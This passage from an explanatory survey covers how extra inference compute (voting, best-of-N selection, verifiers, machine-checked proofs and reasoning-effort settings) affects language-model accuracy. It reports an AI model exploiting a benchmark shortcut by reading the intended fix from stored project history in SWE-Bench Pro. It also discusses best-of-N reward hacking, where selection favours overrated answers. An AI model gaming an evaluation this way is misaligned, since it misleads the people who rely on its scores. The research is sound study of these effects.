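How accuracy changes with more votes depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If the worker is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, extra votes help at first only if more than about 26% of the questions are easy. Otherwise they hurt from the start. (The paper's theorem states this condition the wrong way round, but its proof gives the correct formula.) Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If the worker is right 65% of the time on half the questions and 10% on the rest, accuracy dips from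 37.5% with one vote to 37.3% with three, then climbs towards 50% as votes are added.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how to predict the best number of calls. For a mix of two difficulty levels with two possible answers, let α be the share of easy questions, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of a correct answer on easy and difficult ones. The best number is then roughly

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

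For the worked example this gives 2 ln 8 / ln 2.75, or about 4.1, which lies between the two best odd numbers, three and five.

Real benchmarks have more than two difficulty levels, so for these they fit a curve to each question. They assume that the chance of an error on an easy question, or of a correct answer on a difficult one, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of calls. Averaging the curves gives a forecast for the whole benchmark. On AVeriTeC, they fitted the curves to results from six budgets ranging from 2 to 100 calls, then accurately predicted the results for other numbers of calls. The method needs sample questions with known answers, and it chooses one budget for all questions. It can therefore find the budget with the best average accuracy, but whenever that budget is more than one call, accuracy on difficult questions is still lower than it would be with a single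 call.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer most individual questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. For the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but the chance fell on 65.7% of the questions. These figures include any drop, even one from 5% to zero, so some of the losses are only of occasional lucky guesses. Others were serious, with the largest at 47 percentage points.

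Knowing the best number of votes for each question could have raised Qwen's accuracy to perhaps 44–46%, after allowing for overfitting. Bahuguna tried to get some of this gain by stopping at eight answers if at least three quarters of them agreed and otherwise taking all 64. This scored 36.8%, almost the same as always using 64. Even when Qwen's samples agreed most strongly, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Neither model is built for long reasoning, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so stronger models may behave differently.

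### Repeating the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem also requires independent voters. Samples from one model on one question are independent in the sense that no run affects another. But each run has the same chance of being right, and further runs can't improve that chance. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two sources of error. If the correct answer has probability p, its share of n votes misses the ideal value of 1 by an average squared error of

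p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)².

When p is 0.45, going from one vote to ten cuts the first term from 0.25 to 0.025, but the second term stays at 0.30 regardless of the number of votes.

Across a set of questions, this shows up as correlated errors. In the worked example, the second answer is wrong 48% of the time after a wrong first answer, but only 25% of the time after a right one, because a wrong first answer suggests a harder question. The ratio of these figures is 1.9, and it would be 1 if errors were unrelated.

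*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, measures this ratio by giving each problem to a model twice with different documents. The ratio was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors came from stable false beliefs. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because any variation in difficulty between problems raises it above 1, but the higher values suggest that a second attempt usually repeats the failure.

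*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions and reworded versions of them. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and 60% of their errors were highly consistent across the versions. Nearly half of all errors were the same wrong answer every time, so voting across the rewordings could not have corrected them.

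### Do different models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to poll different models, but they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed on about 60% of such questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

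Kohli's measure shows what this costs a panel. It starts from the correlation between two models' errors, scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. If k models have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, though nine independent voters of their quality would almost never be wrong together. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

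Two other benchmarks compare a vote among several models with the best single model in the group. *From Small to Large* (2026) polls twelve models on medical questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polls fifteen on legal questions. The table also includes Kohli's results on three sets of language questions.

| Questions | Voters | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
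| Language, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Language, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Language, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Medicine | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The medical panel cost 10.2 times as much as its best member. The panel's best group of four, chosen with hindsight, gained 1.1 points for 3.1 times the price. On the legal questions, the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

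These panels disappoint partly because of shared errors, but adding a weaker model can also lower accuracy when its errors are independent. If three independent voters are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 82% of the time, because the two weaker voters can outvote the strongest.

Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

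### Choosing a threshold other than a majority

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (July 2026), Li and Hai examined committees that approve or reject something, such as a piece of code. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and spotting common misconceptions.

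Their mathematical model gives each agent an underlying score made up of a part that all agents share and a part of its own. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common part. A larger committee averages out the individual parts but does nothing about the common one. If each agent is right with probability p above one half, an infinitely large majority vote is still wrong with probability

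Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between open models from different families, the measured correlation averaged about 0.6. With agents that are right 80% of the time, that leaves an error rate of about 14% however large the committee is, compared with 20% for one agent. For repeated samples from a single model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than one.

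A committee can also use a threshold other than a majority. If approving bad code is much worse than rejecting good code, it can require six approvals out of seven. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose thresholds, and tested the thresholds on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Most of the improvement came from choosing the threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is, which lowered the loss to 52.50 even when errors were assumed to be independent. Accounting for the measured correlations lowered it further to 50.77.

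Correlated errors can also make unanimity misleading. If models share more errors on bad items than on good ones, a unanimous approval may mean they all missed the same fault.

### How much voting adds to reasoning models

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before answering, so a single attempt already includes some checking, but voting can still help. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one answer with a vote over 512 answers on two recent mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The last column shows how many tokens, or word fragments, the models generated for the whole competition.

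| Model and competition | One answer | 512 votes | Tokens for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 323 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 409 million |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 449 million |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 276 million |

These gains seem hard to reconcile with the near-perfect correlation that Li and Hai measured between samples from one model, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference. When the only options are approve and reject, all wrong votes go to the same answer. A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, and a slip in a long calculation can lead to any of them, so the correct answer can win with a modest share of the votes.

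Extra samples can help less when a model rarely fails. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems that it already got 98% right. Fifteen samples raised this to 99.6% but used about 15 times the tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on questions that combine facts from several documents. Its mathematics score peaked at around ten samples and dropped slightly after 15. Loo attributes the drop to noise from the extra samples, but it might be due to chance, since the test used only 250 questions, or to the use of another model to choose the consensus answer instead of counting votes.

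Voting can take fewer tokens if the votes are weighted. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off each chain of reasoning three quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again. On the February 2026 HMMT problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached its original answer again 88% of the time when that answer was correct and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Across five models and four benchmarks, giving more weight to answers the model reached again matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

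This weighting can also correct some questions that a plain vote gets wrong. With two possible answers, if correct ones come back at rate r_C and wrong ones at rate r_W, a large weighted vote is right whenever p is above r_W / (r_C + r_W). Rates of 88% and 48% lower the threshold from 50% to about 35%, so the harder half of the worked example would improve with more votes. But the measured rates are averages over many problems, and on a particular problem a wrong answer may come back just as reliably as a correct one.

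Once a vote has settled, more answers from the same model add little. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 answers per problem from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They then collected eight more and changed the result only if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one. Eight more answers from the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven had to agree. It worked better to have the model write programs to calculate the answer. When six outputs had to match, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Adding a second model sometimes helped a weaker one, but Ma and Zhang found no clear gain over using the stronger model alone, even when it had only eight votes.

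The original votes were right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the wrong votes, the correct answer was among the 16 answers but lost the vote. In the other 57%, it never appeared, so even a perfect judge choosing from those answers would have failed.

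## Does generating more attempts and picking the best help?

Even a perfect judge is limited by coverage, the share of questions on which at least one attempt is correct. Adding attempts can't reduce coverage, because any correct attempt stays in the set. But extra attempts improve the final answer only if the selection step can identify a correct one.

### Finding the correct attempt

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and final accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted 128 mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times each. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to select the correct answers by voting, by taking the attempt that a verifier, here a reward model, scored highest (best-of-N), and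 by a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Most of the extra coverage came from answers the model rarely found. If a worker answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.001, that chance is about 10% for 100 attempts and almost 100% for 10,000. But only about ten of the 10,000 attempts will be correct, so a vote will almost certainly pick a wrong answer, though a good judge might pick a correct one. Brown and colleagues read 105 lines of reasoning that had led to correct answers on the easier GSM8K problems, and more than 90% were sound, even on problems the model usually got wrong.

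Across a whole benchmark, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. Some very weak models gained enormously. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, though some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the grading looked only at the final answer. There were also limits. No Pythia model solved a single problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, in 10,000 attempts.

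Selection is easier when a program can test the attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. A problem counted as solved if a fix passed the project's tests, but for 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix.

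Reward models have improved since 2024, but best-of-N accuracy still lags behind coverage. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, rescored Brown and colleagues' attempts with six newer reward models. As the number of attempts grew, coverage rose quickly, while best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. The attempts came from older models such as Llama 3 and Pythia, so the study did not test newer workers.

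### The ceiling set by an imperfect test

Suppose a process keeps generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Each program is right with probability p. Right programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. On any one attempt, the chance of getting a right program that passes is p, and the chance of getting a wrong program that passes is (1 − p)f. If the program fails, the process tries again with the same odds. The program that it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

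p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. If p is 0.01 and f is 0.02, an accepted program is right only about 34% of the time, no matter how many attempts are generated.

| Maximum attempts | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% |
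| 1,000 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% |

A test that lets through only 0.2% of wrong programs would raise the ceiling to 83%. Keeping the original test but using a worker that is right half the time would raise it to 98%. Adding a second test that also lets through 2% of wrong programs would raise it to 96%, provided that wrong programs that pass the first test are no more likely than other wrong programs to pass the second. In this example, using the budget for better checking helps far more than using it for a thousand extra attempts.

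In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found such ceilings in practice. They generated at least 200 programs per model for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding problems, and used its ordinary tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution converted every number to a whole number, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

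Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single untested program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The effect came largely from the tasks with the poorest tests, so the maximum accuracy these models could reach would be higher on a benchmark with better tests.

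### When another attempt lowers expected value

In the table above, the chance of accepting a correct program never falls as attempts are added. More attempts hurt only if accepting a wrong program is worse than accepting nothing, as it often is when people will rely on the program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if compute was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

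On one question with fixed p and f, each extra attempt changes the expected value in the same direction, so the best number of attempts is either zero or unlimited. An accepted program in the example above is right about a third of the time, so attempts lose value on average if the loss from a wrong program is more than about half the gain from a right one. When questions differ, the best number can fall in between. Suppose the worker is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. The test again lets through 2% of wrong programs, and accepting a right program gains 1 while accepting a wrong one loses 4. The average value per question is then 0.36 with one attempt, 0.40 with two, 0.38 with three, 0.18 with ten and −0.62 with 100. Two attempts are enough for most of the easier questions, so later attempts go mostly to questions where a program that passes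 is probably wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out early. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N has a further problem because it picks the attempt with the highest score instead of stopping at the first one that passes. A reward model overrates some attempts and underrates others, and the highest-scoring attempt is especially likely to be overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Searching through more attempts increases the top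 score, but beyond some point it can reduce the quality of the chosen attempt, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people to judge thousands of answers. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and called its scores "gold". They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, had a smaller model choose the best of n answers, and looked up the gold score of the answer it chose. The average gain in gold score over a single attempt closely followed

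R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection moves the returned answers from the worker's usual ones, and its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gain is greatest when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero when d is α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for 10 attempts, 1.00 for 100, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 60,000. It peaks at around 150 attempts and reaches zero at around 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n, so a researcher who stopped at a few hundred attempts could easily miss it.

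Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, a higher score still means higher quality on average, just by less than the score suggests. Something has to go wrong specifically among the highest scores. Yano and colleagues show how this can happen when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few attempts, the difference in averages matters most. With very many, the top score tends to come from the group with the wider spread. For normally distributed scores, the changeover happens at very roughly

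n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, it is about 7. Far beyond n*, accuracy on the question approaches zero, which is worse than a single attempt. In the real scores that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had higher averages, and wrong ones often had the wider spread.

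Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the true quality of best-of-N answers changes direction at most once as N grows. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that quality never recovers once an extra attempt has stopped helping if the average true quality of answers rises with their score up to some point and falls after it. This condition can fail when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions that peak at different points, so a drop in the benchmark average doesn't prove that more attempts would lower it further.

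Training the reward model on more data makes it worthwhile to generate more attempts, but the added gain is small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger model, and searched through up to 8,192 attempts per question. The greatest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the number of attempts should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Generating more attempts than that risks over-optimisation, and generating fewer leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused.

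### Selection rules that don't get worse

When more attempts would lower accuracy, one response is to stop generating them early. Khalaf and colleagues estimate the best number of attempts from examples whose true quality is known. Yano and colleagues' method doesn't need such examples. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores on a question as they arrive, and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. It stops if the other distribution is wider and the number of attempts has passed n*, the estimated best number. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimisation, this method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, and used fewer attempts. It gave no improvement where accuracy was still rising.

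Other methods still generate many attempts but put less trust in the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call a method scaling-monotonic if a larger N doesn't make it worse. They prove that best-of-N lacks this property, and *Best-of-Majority* (2025) shows that majority voting lacks it too. Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer the worker would rarely give. On GSM8K, best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew, while the alternative levelled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly discounts uncertain scores, and reports that accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with N.

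A much simpler rule comes from Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Choose a number M, generate N answers, and return one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. If M is 50 and N is 1,000, the process picks at random from the top 20. Let ε be how often the reward model is wrong about which of two ordinary answers is better, and let E(M) be a penalty for good answers that are too rare to find in about M attempts. Leaving out constant factors, the rule falls short of a chosen ideal by at most

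E(M) + Mε + 1/N.

The corresponding limit for best-of-N contains a term that grows with Nε, so the reward model's errors matter more as N rises. Here those errors are multiplied by M, which stays fixed. Quality means how often the chosen answer would be preferred to an ordinary one, as judged by people or whatever else defines true quality.

But in the same formula, the last term is tiny once N is much larger than M, so further attempts hardly change anything. Raising M makes the search more powerful but also lets in more of the reward model's errors, and someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N to remain the usual method when people don't need protection against a larger N.

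No selection rule can fully make up for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that any rule will, in some cases, fall short by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the average squared error of the scores and C measures how much less often the actual worker gives good answers than an ideal one would. If C is 100 and the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.125, even with unlimited attempts.

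Practical results are also mixed outside language tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots, using scores for both safety and task success. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

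### Judging attempts where they disagree

Best-of-N usually has a verifier score each whole attempt. It may be easier to find the first step where two attempts differ and judge only that step. In the calendar question from earlier, three of five workers answer May because they think 2027 is a leap year. Their working matches that of the others until February, when they write 29 days instead of 28. The judge then only has to decide whether 2027 is a leap year.

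*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AgentAuditor, that works this way. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges similar ones, forming a tree that branches wherever the attempts diverge. At each branch, a language model reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps on each side, then picks the better-supported side. The system can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong. A model may simply favour the more popular side, so Yang and colleagues trained theirs on examples where popularity did not reliably indicate the correct branch.

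Replacing majority voting with AgentAuditor in four existing multi-agent systems, each tested on four benchmarks, raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average. In one system where agents debate, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.4% on GSM8K. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question for judging, compared with 1,762 for a model that read every attempt in full.

The gains came from questions where the majority was wrong but some agent was right. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor found the correct answer in 65% of these cases, while the model that read whole attempts found it in 7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the correct answer 97% of the time. It therefore does worse than voting on a few questions, but at these rates it is more accurate overall if there is at least one question where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right. On AMC, a set of harder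 competition problems, it found the correct answer in 82% of the cases where the majority was wrong but some agent was right. However, the AMC percentages match fractions with denominators of 11 and 12, which suggests very small groups.

All these tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones gained less. With Qwen-7B, the debate system's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 93.6% to 94.1%. Yang and colleagues also point out that the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because there is then no branch to judge.

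### Machine-checked proofs

If the verifier never accepts a wrong attempt (f = 0), the ceiling is 100%, and the chance of returning a right answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A worker that finds a proof 1% of the time succeeds 63% of the time in 100 attempts and 99% of the time in 500. More attempts never lower this chance on any question, so the process achieves dominance. If the verifier sometimes rejects a correct proof or runs out of time on one, the process needs more attempts. If p is zero, the process returns no answer instead of a wrong one.

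Proof checkers come close to this ideal. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Brown and colleagues used it on 130 formal competition problems. They could return any proof the checker accepted, so higher coverage meant more solved problems. With enough attempts, the small Llama model solved more of the problems than the much stronger GPT-4o did in one attempt.

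In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). This is good evidence that people can rely on a very long piece of machine reasoning without following it. The case doesn't show how many attempts such a proof needs, though, because Alpöge guided the approach, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

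Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, provided that the checking program has no relevant bug. Independent checking programs make an undetected bug much less likely. People still have to confirm that the proof adds no unwanted axioms and that the formal statement means what they intended. Checking the statement's meaning can take little work even when the proof is enormous. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even number or has a real part of one half. A mathematician can compare that sentence and the definition of the zeta function with their formal versions, which takes the same work whether the proof has a thousand lines or several million.

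A less familiar statement is easy to get wrong. For example, someone might ask for a proof that every even prime greater than 2 has some property. There are no such primes, so the statement is true whatever the property is, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it even though the proof would be useless.

If an AI system writes the formal statement as well as the proof, the ceiling can return. As an invented example, suppose it translates a hard question into Lean correctly 95% of the time, and the other 5% of its translations are accidentally trivial to prove. It proves 1% of the correct translations and all of the trivial ones. If it tries a new translation after each failure, only about 16% of the proofs it eventually returns will answer the original question. Having a person approve the statement before the search begins avoids this problem. Such approval is harder for the tasks that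 interested Christiano and colleagues, such as judging the design of a transit system, because nobody knows how to formally state everything a good design must achieve.

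## Does reasoning for longer help?

A worker can also use a larger budget to continue a single attempt. Reasoning models do this by writing out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. The extra working lets a model take more steps and gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. But a single chain of reasoning has no separate aggregator to compare earlier conclusions with later ones. If a model working on the calendar question reaches August and then changes its answer to May, the final answer is May.

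### Ways to set the length

In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that letting a model think for longer can be more effective than making it larger. Early in 2025, other researchers introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons, with an open model, s1-32B. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how it works. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model tries to finish too early, the program suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait" to encourage the model to continue. s1-32B scored higher on reasoning tasks as its budget grew.

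Developers now usually train a model to work at several effort levels, such as low, medium and high, and users choose one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3's reasoning is cut off when it reaches a limit. Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for each problem, and Inkling's gave the model an effort value during training and penalised every token it used. "High" can therefore mean different things in different models. None of these methods guarantees that higher effort will do at least as well as lower effort, because they mostly reward a model for keeping to a certain length.

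### Scores at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on four benchmarks. AIME and GPQA Diamond consist of single questions, and their scores are averages over several attempts. In Terminal-Bench an agent works through a computing task, and in SWE-Bench Pro it repairs software. The researchers ran each of these tasks once per setting. Some of the results are below, in per cent.

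| Benchmark and model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6-luna | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
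| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected), GPT-5.6-sol | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected), Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

On AIME, seven of the eight models did better at their highest tested setting than at their lowest reasoning setting, often by a lot. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96.3% to 95.3%. Results on the agent tasks were less regular, but the SWE-Bench Pro test had only 44 tasks, so Claude Sonnet 5's decline between low and extra high was three tasks.

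"Corrected" means that Sun and colleagues removed a shortcut they had found in SWE-Bench Pro. In the original version, a project's stored history could contain the fix that the agent was supposed to write. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings.

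Models also seem to fail some tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. The extra effort didn't necessarily cause those eight failures, because a model with an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues used four runs per task on another benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce.

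Very large budgets can reveal abilities that do not show up in ordinary tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) allowed models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Scores kept rising well past those limits on Terminal-Bench, the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. But the token budgets also covered tool use and revised answers, and the reasoning in any single call to the model was limited to 16,000 tokens. In one version of the test, the models received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one, so more tokens could not lower the score.

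Results from late 2026 also depend heavily on the model. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large corporate data-analysis jobs. GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in reasoning effort, including gains of 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra high. From medium to high, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 to 26.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max from 26.3 to 24.4. Qwen's score may have fallen because it can hold less text at once than the other models, and longer reasoning uses up that space sooner.

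When a model has misread the evidence, more reasoning may not help much. GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% of the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) without reasoning and 10.6% at its highest reasoning effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 scored no higher at 31 times the cost. *An Exam for Active Observers* concludes that the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image. *CaveBench* (2026) has models work out the physics of an apparatus from pictures. Higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%, possibly because the Gemini model noticed more details and misinterpreted them.

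Longer reasoning adds little when a model already does well. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that, on a task of identifying a word's meaning in context, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which started at 95.0%, and 7.3 points for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra ranked items by their expected experimental results. At maximum effort it typically took 4.8 times as long as at medium effort but scored no better on 100 tasks. It wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that draft was as good as the final version. Its later changes moved items in the right direction no more often than random swaps would have.

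### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

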